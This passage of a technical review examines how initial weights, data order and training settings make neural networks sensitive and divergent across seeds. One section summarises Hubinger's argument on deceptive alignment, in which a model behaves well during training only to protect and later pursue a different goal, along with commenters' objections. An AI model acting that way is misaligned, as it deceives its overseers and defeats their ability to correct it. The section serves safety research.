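The result is a riddled basin, in which every region around a starting point, however small, contains a positive volume of points that lead elsewhere. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) found a different structure, with fractal borders between training settings that work and settings that fail. Those borders have detail at every scale but no volume, so almost every point lies a nonzero distance from them.

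Ly and Gong measured how much precision helps. They trained pairs of networks whose initial weights differed by at most ε and recorded the fraction f(ε) of pairs that ended in different places. For small ε,

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

with an exponent φ of about 0.080. A smooth border would give an exponent of 1, so halving the error in the initial weights would halve the chance of a wrong prediction. With an exponent of 0.080, halving that chance requires weights about 5,800 times more precise, or almost four orders of magnitude. Seven extra decimal digits would cut it by a factor of only 3.6.

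Ly and Gong conclude that no increase in precision can overcome this limit, but their exponent supports a slightly weaker claim. A riddled basin rules out certainty at any finite precision. Because the exponent is above zero, greater precision still reduces the chance of error, but too slowly to be useful in practice.

### From four weights to real networks

The four-weight network has a riddled basin only when the step size is large. Ly and Gong found no riddling at a step size of 0.1, and a mixture of riddled and ordinary regions at 1. The mechanism also requires weights that never settle, but many training recipes shrink the step size towards zero by the end. In those runs, riddling could apply only while the steps are still large.

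Ly and Gong trained about 500,000 deeper networks to look for similar behaviour. Their main example was a 12-layer image classifier, reduced to 12,036 weights, which learned handwritten digits from data with half the labels deliberately wrong. During training, some neurons in the last hidden layer shrank to nothing, and the researchers classed each network's outcome by which neurons had vanished. Starting weights taken from a two-dimensional slice led to 1,772 different outcomes. As the researchers reduced the distance between starting weights over ten orders of magnitude, the chance of different outcomes stayed the same (the exponent relating that chance to distance was 0.000 ± 0.002). Among runs that differed only in the last binary digit of single weights, 47.7% of pairs had different outcomes.

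Two networks that lose different neurons may still compute the same function, so Ly and Gong also compared the networks' answers. Pairs of networks disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs, however close their starting points were. Excluding those that collapsed entirely, networks from the same slice averaged 97.6% accuracy on test images. Two networks with that accuracy can disagree on at most 4.8% of the test images, so 2.9% is a substantial share of the possible disagreement, even though most answers were the same. Training without wrong labels gave a similar result.

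Riddling predicts this flat line, but ordinary exponential growth could produce it too. The networks trained for about 14,000 steps, so a disturbance of one ten-billionth would reach full size by the end if it grew by only 0.16% per step, and larger disturbances would reach it sooner. The destinations would then look equally unpredictable at every scale tested, even if the pattern became smooth at finer scales. Ly and Gong call their results consistent with riddling and present it as a candidate explanation. They could check each condition for riddling directly in the four-weight network, which is much harder to do in a deep one.

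The evidence that tiny disturbances can change a deep network's answers holds whichever explanation is right, but it depends on the step size. When Ly and Gong trained BERT further to judge whether film reviews were positive, pairs of models disagreed on 27% of reviews at a nearly optimal step size and on 0.1% at one 500 times smaller. The larger figure needs some caution because some of the runs may have trained badly. With only two possible answers, one model must be wrong whenever a pair disagrees, so the models' average error must have been at least 13.5%.

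Designers can't avoid the problem just by taking smaller steps, because in most of the settings Ly and Gong tested, step sizes that made the outcome reproducible also made performance worse. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with training speed. A network reached 90% validation accuracy soonest at about the step size where nearly all starting points had become sensitive to small disturbances. With smaller steps it learned more slowly, and much larger steps made training unstable.

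### Forgetting the scale but not the disturbance

Kwok and colleagues found that Adam and weight decay made their networks more sensitive to disturbance, while Das and colleagues found that the same two ingredients helped erase the effect of the initial scale. These findings are compatible because Das and colleagues measured whether average accuracy depended on the scale of the initial weights, whereas Kwok and colleagues tested whether two nearly identical runs ended in the same loss basin. Every run can reach a good solution from any initial scale even if a tiny disturbance determines which good solution it reaches.

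In a two-weight network, weight decay can determine the final size of the weights while a small difference in their initial values decides their sign. An example is the loss ½(ab − 1)² with weight decay of 0.1. Under gradient flow, weight decay again shrinks the imbalance a² − b² to zero, and the two best solutions are about (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95). The sign of a + b never changes during training, so it decides which solution the network reaches. A run from (1, −0.99) ends at the positive solution and a run from (0.99, −1) ends at the negative one, although each initial weight differs by only 0.01 between the runs.

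In this example weight decay merely fails to remove the sensitivity. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove that it can also add to it. Without weight decay, they calculate the largest step size from which this network still reaches a solution. For almost every start it is the smaller of 1 and

8 / (S + √(S² − 16(ab − 1)))

where S = a² + b². From the start (2, 0.1) the limit is about 0.85. Close to the limit, an arbitrarily small change in the start can lead to a solution with weights as large as one likes, or to the point (0, 0), which isn't a solution. The border between starts that converge and starts that don't is still smooth. Once they add weight decay, that border becomes a fractal, and a tiny change near it can switch training between the nearest and the farthest of the best solutions.

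The theorem applies only near the largest usable step size, and Liang and Montúfar contrast training there with the stable behaviour at smaller steps. All the best solutions in their model compute the same function, so the disturbance changes the weights but not the behaviour. The theorem proves that weight decay can increase sensitivity, but it doesn't establish whether the same mechanism was at work in Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers. Kwok and colleagues suspected that Adam and weight decay had changed how sharply curved the loss was.

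### Path dependence and deceptive alignment

Path dependence matters to some AI safety researchers because it affects what they can predict about a model's goals. Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022) contrasts two extremes. With high path dependence, different runs can produce very different models, depending on the order in which each model acquires its parts, while with low path dependence, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution.

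Hubinger is concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. A model that really has the intended goal would behave identically in training, so which of the two emerges depends on the inductive biases of the training process, which favour some models over others that perform equally well.

Under high path dependence, Hubinger compares the routes by which training might reach each kind of model. Each starts with a model whose goals only roughly match the intended ones, like a video game agent that has learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. Training could perfect these goals before the model understands that it is being trained. Hubinger thinks this unlikely, because each refinement brings less benefit than the last, so training will also improve the model's knowledge of the world in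 the meantime. Training could also replace the rough goals with a pointer to the model's own knowledge of what its designers want. But the pointer has to be exact, and there would be many slightly wrong ones, such as "whatever the person in that chair says". The third route only extends the rough goals into the long term. The model then has a reason to perform well in training, to protect its goals from change. Hubinger considers this the easiest modification for gradient descent to make.

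When path dependence is low, the order of events in training has little effect on the result, so Hubinger compares the finished models. Hubinger argues that almost any long-term goal would lead a model to deceive, so a deceptive model can have a very simple goal, and a preference for simplicity favours it. A preference for fast computation would work against deception, because a deceptive model has to work out on every task that behaving well serves its real goal. Hubinger expects designers to avoid a strong preference for speed, since it would make models less capable, and concludes that training favours deception whether path dependence is high or low.

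In the comments, Robert Kirk doubted that extending goals into the long term is a simple change, since the model must already be able to plan that far ahead. He also objected to the simplicity argument, saying that an honest model need be no more complicated than a deceptive one. A deceptive model must represent what the designers want in order to perform well in training, and an honest model could use the same representation as its goal. David Johnston argued that Hubinger's analysis of high path dependence doesn't include any path dependence, because if every step reduces the loss on the whole dataset as fast as possible, the order of the data doesn't affect the resulting model. Hubinger put the chance of an existential catastrophe from deceptive alignment at about 60%, which Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, called "quite implausible".

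In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence. He cited the finding by Mingard and colleagues that SGD reaches a given function about as often as random sampling does. As evidence against low path dependence, he cited BERT models that were fine-tuned on identical data but handled new kinds of input very differently. The disturbance experiments add to the evidence for high path dependence, but none measured anything like a goal. Two image classifiers in different loss basins, for example, may differ only in which blurry photographs they misclassify.

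They do help to separate two properties that "high path dependence" combines. One is that small changes to a run alter the final model. The other is that the model's state partway through training predicts how it will turn out, which is necessary for catching deception early. In ResNet-20, the first property was strong at the start but faded quickly, and as it faded, the final basin became easier to predict from the current state. Hubinger allows for mixed cases. A model could be highly sensitive to small changes at first and still be suitable for checks during most of its training.

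Language models may be harder to check in this way. Hubinger expects pretraining, which has the simple objective of predicting text, to be less likely to produce deception than later training towards a complicated objective such as human approval. If so, the later stage matters most, and Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining could make the outcome of that stage less stable.

Hubinger's argument, though, concerns which kind of model training usually produces, so it doesn't require predicting an individual run. If tiny disturbances made training equally likely to reach any of a thousand solutions, and 900 of them were deceptive, deception would still be the likely result. Sensitivity to these disturbances would undermine the argument only if it also made those proportions impossible to estimate.

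### Whether the start still explains the end

If the noise and arithmetic are fixed, the initial weights determine the finished network exactly, even in a riddled basin. It is then true to say that a run ended in one place rather than another because of its initial weights.

That answer explains very little in the sensitive regime. A useful explanation identifies a feature of the initial weights and supports predictions about other initial weights that share it. If changing the last digit of one weight would have altered the outcome, that digit made a difference, but so might the last digits of many other weights, and nobody can tell how changing any of them would affect the outcome without training the network. Ly and Gong found that new random initial weights caused about as much variation in test accuracy as flipping one bit, which suggests that, at least for that measure, no broader feature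 of the initial weights matters more than a single bit.

The scale of the initial weights can still explain a network's behaviour well when the particular random draw does not. Das and colleagues' slow SGD runs from large initial weights generalised badly on average over ten draws, so the scale predicts the result of a new run. The training rule can likewise explain how often each outcome occurs. In the four-weight network, the step size, rather than any particular starting point, determines whether there is a chaotic attractor from which training runs can escape.

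Kolen and Pollack thought the sensitivity they had found didn't matter for engineering, because an engineer who has found good weights can copy them. They thought it mattered a great deal for science, and they asked researchers to publish their exact initial weights so that others could repeat the results. That may not be enough on modern hardware, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. Ly and Gong found that rounding errors of this size changed the outcome about as much as a new seed did.

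## How alike networks trained from different seeds turn out

The four positions lead to different predictions about networks that differ only in their seed. If training erases the starting point, or if nearly all solutions behave alike, such networks should turn out much the same. If the initial weights or small early disturbances determine the outcome, the networks should differ in ways that matter to a user. Which prediction holds depends on what counts as the same.

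### Lining up the neurons

In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in neuron order explain nearly all of the loss barrier between independently trained networks. As Ito, Yamada and colleagues put it in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), if two networks are wide enough, some reordering of one network's neurons will very probably bring the barrier close to zero. If the conjecture is right, every seed leads to the same loss basin, apart from the numbering of the neurons.

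Ainsworth and colleagues gave the conjecture early support in 2022, when they reordered the neurons of unusually wide ResNets and found no barrier between the networks. On CIFAR-10, reordering lowered the barrier far enough only when ResNet-20 was 32 times its normal width and VGG-16, another image classifier, was four times its own. Barriers remained between narrow networks, and Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that neuron order was only part of the explanation.

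Transformers can also be equivalent in ways other than reordering. At each position in the text, a Transformer keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Rotating all these lists in the same way, and adjusting the weights that read and write them to match, leaves the network's function unchanged. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, searched for rotations as well as reorderings to align networks trained from different seeds. The table gives the barrier that remained between these networks.

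| Alignment | Image Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Small GPT-2-style language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Reordering and rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The search optimised directly for a low barrier, but it could use only transformations that leave a network's function unchanged. The two image Transformers therefore have equivalent versions in the same loss basin. The six-layer language models came close, but a barrier remained between them.

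The absence of a barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they learned the same thing. Ito and colleagues averaged the weights of very wide networks without first reordering the neurons to align them. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the averaged network was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. When they did reorder the neurons, the drop was 5.1 points.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose two networks each have one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons without offsets. Network A uses only the first ten neurons, network B uses only the last ten, and all other weights are zero. Averaging the two halves every incoming and every outgoing weight, so the result computes

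¼f_A(x) + ¼f_B(x)

The factor of ¼ doesn't affect which class scores highest, so the averaged network gives the same labels as adding A's and B's scores would, even if A and B have nothing in common. Ito and colleagues found that real networks get closer to this as they get wider, because each network's weights hardly respond to the other's signals. The effect depends on weight decay, which confines the weights to relatively few directions, and it disappeared when they weakened the decay. A low barrier between very wide networks is therefore weak evidence that training has erased the effect of the seed.

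Even when two runs learn the same features, the initial weights usually determine which neuron represents which feature. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) examines how to remove this dependence. A designer can fix a different random subset of each neuron's weights at values that stay the same in every run, so the neurons are no longer interchangeable. Each neuron may then take on the same role whatever the seed, and averaging the weights of trained networks can work well without first aligning their neurons.

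The method can fail because real inputs contain many correlations. A neuron with no connection to one pixel can often recover that pixel's value from others, so it can still perform another neuron's function. It may need larger weights, in which case weight decay favours the neuron that can perform the function with smaller ones.

### Whether the same circuits recur

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a recognisable computation. If every seed produced the same circuits, an explanation of one trained network would also hold for the others.

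The most detailed comparisons use modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers on a clock with 59 positions. The networks usually learned to place the numbers around a circle, but they then used the circle in different ways. On an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, the two main methods work as follows:

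- **The Clock algorithm** adds the angles. The numbers 1 and 3 sit at 30 and 90 degrees, which add up to 120 degrees, the position of 4.
- **The Pizza algorithm** averages the two points. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 60 degrees, half of 120. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in exactly the opposite direction, at 240 degrees. The network treats both directions as 4, like two opposite slices of a pizza.

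The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. Networks compensate by arranging the numbers on several circles in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

A standard Transformer learned the Clock algorithm, which needs multiplication, an operation that attention can perform. A version with fixed attention learned the Pizza algorithm, which needs only absolute values, and these are easy to build from ReLU neurons. Zhong and colleagues report that small changes to the initial weights can also change which algorithm a network learns, but their clearest contrast is between the two architectures, so it provides little evidence about the effect of seeds.

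McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both algorithms are versions of a single method, which resembles using the Chinese Remainder Theorem to identify a number from a few remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each neuron responds in a wave as the inputs go round the circle, and is active only for a limited group of possible answers. Neurons with different frequencies pick out different groups, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share.

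In a simplified model with m frequencies f₁ to f_m, a candidate answer k gets the score

h(k) = Σ cos(2πf_ℓ(k − c)/n)

where c is the correct answer and n is the number of positions on the clock. The correct answer always scores m. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound on how many random frequencies the network needs for c to win clearly. With 59 positions, five are enough for a 90% chance that c beats every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. With 5,900 positions, nine are enough.

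A clock with 59 positions has 29 possible frequencies, which allow 118,755 different sets of five. Two networks could therefore use the same abstract method without sharing any frequencies. Whether they count as having learned the same circuit depends on whether the description of the circuit includes its frequencies.

A broad enough description would cover any two networks, so a useful one has to predict something. This one predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues found this growth in all three kinds of network they tested. Earlier, in 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had proposed one algorithm for both modular addition and rearranging lists, but Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained on lists under the same conditions and found a different mechanism.

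### Attention heads in language models

Language models are too complicated for this kind of complete explanation, so researchers compare their parts. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head has its own pattern of attention to earlier tokens. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 kinds of GPT-style model with 7 million to 124 million weights. They used 50 seeds for each smaller kind and five for the largest. They matched each head with the head in the same layer of every other model that had the most similar attention pattern, then averaged the similarities.

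In an eight-layer model, the average similarity across seeds was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Other deep models showed the same dip in the middle. Heads in the middle layers were also the least like their neighbours within a single model, so when one has no close match in a network trained from another seed, something more distinctive is lost.

A score of 0.70 doesn't mean that the heads are 70% the same, because any two heads agree to some extent. Attention weights are never negative, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends entirely to itself in every head. Choosing the best match raises the score further. Bali and colleagues found that similarity fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Some of that fall may come from the measure, since the guaranteed agreement on the first token counts for less in a longer prompt.

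Using AdamW instead of Adam made the attention heads in deeper models more alike across seeds, with almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kwok and colleagues' finding that weight decay made image classifiers more sensitive to disturbance, because they measured loss barriers, and two models can have similar attention patterns even when a loss barrier separates their weights.

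The residual stream, which collects the output of all the heads, was more alike across seeds than the heads were. Different divisions of work among the heads can apparently produce similar intermediate results. Other coarse features also recur across seeds. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that attend to the previous token appear at roughly the same stage of training in every seed of a model with 14 million weights. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a small model's heads affect its predictions for different kinds of token, and the maps from four seeds have very similar overall shapes.

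Bali and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time and found signs that, in later layers, the heads that varied most between seeds were relatively important to the model's predictions, though the correlations were small and noisy. If the pattern holds, some of the heads most worth explaining in one model are also the least likely to recur in a model trained from another seed.

### Agreement on familiar questions

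Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far PolyPythias models with different seeds agree on individual answers with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected if each model kept its overall preferences among the options but chose independently of the other. Suppose every question has four options and both models choose each option equally often. Then p_e is 0.25, and the κ of about 0.5 between PolyPythias seeds means the two models agree on about 62.5% of the questions, although their average scores are nearly equal.

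Agreement between seeds reached an early peak around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were giving the same wrong default answer at that stage. Agreement later fell as the models learned, so higher agreement isn't always a sign of better training.

Learning followed much the same course across seeds. Models of every size began to improve around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. On most tasks that tested what the models' internal states encoded, such as parts of speech, results levelled off around step 10,000.

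Both outlier runs were at the largest model size. Their loss rose suddenly during training and their accuracy dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues divided each run into stages using summary statistics of its weights, and these two runs left the usual sequence of stages well before their accuracy dropped. However, the method was of little use as an early warning because it needed at least 120,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably. Two failures in ten runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but an average over seeds can hide a failed run.

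### Four phases of convergence

Multiple-choice answers reveal only a model's first choice. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that PolyPythias models give to every possible next token. For two models p and q, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ_s p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

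which is zero when the two models give every token s the same probability and grows as their predictions separate. Averaged over many contexts and five seeds, it passed through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probability. The models are alike because none of them has learned anything.
2. From step 16 to about step 256, they learn how common each token is, and their predictions become much more similar.
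3. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they begin to use the context, each in its own way, and their predictions move sharply apart.
4. After step 2,000, their predictions slowly become more similar again.

The third phase is surprising because every model keeps getting better at predicting the text throughout. Suppose there are four possible next words and the first is correct. Two untrained models each give every word a probability of 25%. After some training, one gives them 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the other gives them 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%. Both have improved on the correct word, but the divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.6 bits because they favour different wrong words.

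Fehlauer and colleagues point out that the fourth phase begins when models become better at using distant context. Researchers link that ability to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. But the step size also peaks at about the same point, and Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that its rise may have affected the earlier phases. The timing alone can't show which change brings the models back together.

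Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest barely reconverged and ended about as far apart as they had started. One of the five seeds at the largest size was an outlier, which probably makes the large models look less alike than they normally are. Models trained from different seeds ended up making similar predictions on common words and function words such as "the", but varied more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the trained models were further apart than untrained ones.

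This fits the idea that training removes the influence of the seed where the data provide enough evidence. The word "the" appears millions of times in the training data and a rare name perhaps a handful, so the data constrain the model's predictions for the name much less. The sample was only 4,662 tokens, all in English.

### The argument that the variation is harmless

Keller Jordan argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that most of the variation in accuracy between seeds is noise from the choice of test examples. Jordan trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from 60,000 seeds, for 64 passes through the data each. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points, a gap that can look like real progress in image classification.

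Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so choosing a seed that did well on one set of images gains almost nothing on new ones.

The reason is that a run's errors on different images are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs labelled one image correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If the two were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. A network's test accuracy therefore behaves like the average of 10,000 biased coin flips, one for each image. Those flips would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points between runs, and the observed value was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that the runs' true accuracy on images of this kind had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

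This is strong evidence that the seed hardly affects how good the classifier is on familiar images. It isn't evidence that the classifiers are the same. Suppose 70% of runs call a certain kind of image a cat and 30% call it a dog. Trained networks tend to be calibrated as a group, which means that about 70% of such images really are cats. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

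and two randomly chosen runs disagree with exactly the same probability. Earlier studies that Jordan cites found this equality in practice, with two networks disagreeing about as often as each of them makes a mistake. Jordan's networks averaged 94.4% accuracy, so two of them should disagree on roughly 5.6% of images. A company that sorts millions of photographs can ignore this, because the errors average out. A person whose medical scan falls in the 5.6% can't.

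The equality also suggests that networks agree more on familiar inputs as they become more accurate, whatever role the seed plays. Higher agreement between larger models may therefore simply reflect their lower error rates.

Jordan found two exceptions to the argument. One is unstable training. When BERT was trained further to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. The other is a change in the kind of input. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimate was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same objects.

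### Two clusters on unfamiliar inputs

A standard deviation of 0.257 points is still small, but networks can differ far more when the training data fit more than one rule. McCoy, Min and Linzen reported in 2019 that BERT models with similar test scores generalised very differently to new kinds of sentence. The bracket-judging Transformers are a more recent example.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that results from different seeds often fall into two clusters with little in between. They trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, one group of runs mostly succeeded on the longer sums and another mostly failed. Single-layer models never succeeded on the longer sums, although they were perfect on lengths seen in training.

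As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model at each size could therefore see an ability appear abruptly even though only its probability had changed. With a different seed, the same series of sizes could show steady improvement.

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained model with half a billion weights, and gave each copy new random weights in its final attention layer and output layer. They then trained the copies further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

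When exam questions made up 10% of the data, one cluster of copies scored close to 0% and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The failing copies had not learned to answer in the required format, so the split reflects differences in learning the format more than differences in knowledge. With 5% exam questions, most copies failed, and with more than 20%, all of them scored about 25% or higher.

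At the 10% mixture, all 80 copies of a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, landed in the successful cluster. The larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Copies of the larger model also split into two clusters when the share of exam questions was lower. Scale seems to have changed the share at which the split occurs without eliminating the split.

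These copies also shared most of their starting weights, unlike models trained from separate seeds. In this experiment, redrawing a small part of the network was enough to produce two clusters, but fully independent models might split differently.

In a third task, greater size caused the split. Zhao and colleagues trained Transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit the examples: moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or moving the first auxiliary there. The rules give different results for "My unicorn that can fly does move", where the second produces the ungrammatical "Can my unicorn that fly does move?"

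Three-layer models trained from 80 seeds formed a single cluster around 70% accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules, so most of them followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models could apply a rule consistently, but the seed still determined which rule some of them applied.

The clusters in the Qwen and grammar experiments remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the test questions, which varies continuously, so they aren't a side effect of marking each answer right or wrong. However, the distribution of the Qwen copies' loss on their general training data had a single smooth peak, so a developer who watched only that loss would not see that the models had split into two kinds.

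### Bias scores and model size

Safety testing often involves this kind of unfamiliar input, and a developer who tests one run would like to know whether the result holds for others. Van der Wal and colleagues measured gender bias in the PolyPythias models. At every size, the models shifted suddenly towards male words between about step 100 and step 1,000, when they were also learning grammatical gender. Their bias scores then varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this variation to the tests, which are short and contain some poor questions, and do not conclude that the models themselves differed in bias. The scores are therefore too unreliable to show whether a safety evaluation of one run would apply to another.

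The effect of scale varied across these experiments. Larger PolyPythias models made more similar predictions, and the larger Qwen model learned the exam format more reliably. But the larger version of BERT was less stable, and the six-layer grammar models behaved differently from one another where the three-layer ones had not. One explanation for most of these results is that larger models more reliably learn whatever the data clearly determine, while the seed can still set what the data leave open. If so, the first two results support the claim that training or the space of solutions determines behaviour, and the grammar result restricts where that claim applies.

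All the models behind these results are small by current standards. The largest had 410 million weights in PolyPythias, 124 million in the comparison of attention heads and 1.5 billion in the Qwen experiment, while the largest openly available models have hundreds of billions or more. Comparisons at an intermediate size are possible but expensive. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights from different seeds, on 210 billion tokens each, but as of the PolyPythias paper they had not released the versions saved during training, which other researchers would need to trace when the runs diverged.

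## Separating the effect of initial weights from that of data order

A new seed usually changes both a model's initial weights and the order of its training data, so a difference between two seeds can't show whether the weights or the order caused it.

To separate the two effects, researchers can use a crossed design, training one model for each combination of several draws of initial weights and several data orders. The table gives test scores from two hypothetical experiments, each with two draws (A and B) and two orders (1 and 2).

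| Initial weights | Data order | Experiment 1 (invented) | Experiment 2 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| A | 2 | 70% | 50% |
| B | 1 | 60% | 50% |
| B | 2 | 50% | 80% |

In experiment 1, switching from draw A to draw B lowers the score by 20 points with either order, and switching from order 1 to order 2 lowers it by 10 points with either draw, so the two effects add up. In experiment 2, both draws average 65% and so do both orders, yet changing either one alone moves the score by 30 points, because the score depends on which draw is paired with which order. An ordinary change of seed changes both the draw and the order, so it compares only the first and last rows. That comparison shows a 30-point drop in experiment 1 and no difference in experiment 2.

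With more draws and orders, the variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) splits into three parts:

total = W + O + I

The total variance across runs is W + O + I, where W comes from the average effect of the initial weights, O from the average effect of the data order, and I from their interaction, which depends on the particular combination of the two. Runs that share their initial weights still vary by O + I, so subtracting that variance from the total gives W. Similarly, runs that share a data order vary by W + I, so subtracting that from the total gives O.

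### The crossed experiment on BERT

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, a 2020 study by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, used this design to fine-tune BERT on four language tasks. The randomly initialised final layer held only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights. On each of the three smaller tasks, the researchers combined 25 random initialisations of that layer with 25 data orders, for 625 runs. On the largest task, they used 15 of each.

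When the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, scores had a standard deviation of 0.061 over all runs, 0.058 among runs with the same initial weights and 0.059 among runs with the same data order. By the formula above, the weights alone account for roughly 10% of the variance, the order alone for about 6%, and their interaction for the rest.

The share attributed to the interaction is probably too high. Dodge and colleagues ran each combination of initial weights and data order only once, so that share also includes any other randomness in the run. Some runs also failed, scoring about the same as always guessing the more common answer. If particular initial weights and a particular data order together make a run fail, the result looks like a strong interaction.

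The average effect of the draw of initial weights was small but probably real. One draw came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth. Dodge and colleagues also compared the best draw with the worst, and the best data order with the worst, and found both differences significant on every task. But the best and worst of 25 will differ somewhat by luck. After a strict correction for the 300 possible pairs (105 on the largest task), only two of the eight differences remain significant, the one between draws on the sentence-matching task and the one between orders on the largest task. Dodge and colleagues suggest that order may matter more on a large dataset because there is more data to order and more updates move the weights away from their initial values.

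### Training from scratch

The BERT runs shared nearly all their starting weights, so they provide little evidence about networks that start entirely at random. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* made a similar comparison for such networks, with 4,000 image classifiers in each condition. It varied the initial weights, the data order and the random alterations to the images, either one at a time or all together. After one pass through the data, varying a single source of randomness gave 25% to 40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 passes, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 percentage points, almost the same as the 0.160 from varying all three.

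Language models show the same pattern. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of models with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each figure comes from five models, which is too few to tell which source has the larger effect.

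In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) scored image generators by a standard measure of how much their images differ statistically from real ones. As a control, they averaged each network's score over several sets of images. Their training method also adds fresh random noise at every step, so they had to separate the effects of initial weights, data order and this noise.

| What varied between training runs | Standard deviation of the score |
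|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Training noise only | 0.336 |
| Initial weights only | 0.294 |
| Data order only | 0.221 |
| Nothing except rounding in the hardware | 0.047 |

If the three sources acted separately, they would combine to 0.50, more than the 0.44 that Dufour and colleagues observed. An interaction between sources produces this kind of excess, because each single-source experiment includes the interaction and adding the results counts it more than once. The table therefore does not show that the initial weights cause 67% of the variation.

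The last row comes from 24 training runs with identical random choices. Rounding errors alone made their weights differ by about 5% or 6% of their size, but the scores hardly changed. Ly and Gong, by contrast, found that rounding errors mattered about as much as a new seed. Ly and Gong trained different networks and measured different things, and a score computed from 50,000 images can hide many differences on individual images.

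In most of these experiments, changing one source of randomness produced most of the spread in scores that came from changing them all. Jordan's coin-flip argument explains this for the image classifiers. Anything that makes two runs diverge also changes which examples they get wrong, and this produces almost all of the spread. This fits the view that small disturbances determine the details of a network's behaviour. It also means that the spread in scores can't show whether a particular set of initial weights has a recognisable effect on the finished model.

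### Recognising a model by its text

Suzuki and colleagues looked for such a mark in the text that models write. They trained language models with a billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens and compared them three at a time. Each model continued up to a million web pages from their first 50 characters. Two classifiers then learned to identify which of the three models had written a given text, a task in which random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. One used only word frequencies, and the other was a Transformer that could also use word order and context.

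| What differed between the three models | Accuracy from word frequencies | Accuracy of the Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Initial weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |
| Step size only | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Weight decay only | 37.9% | 43.0% |

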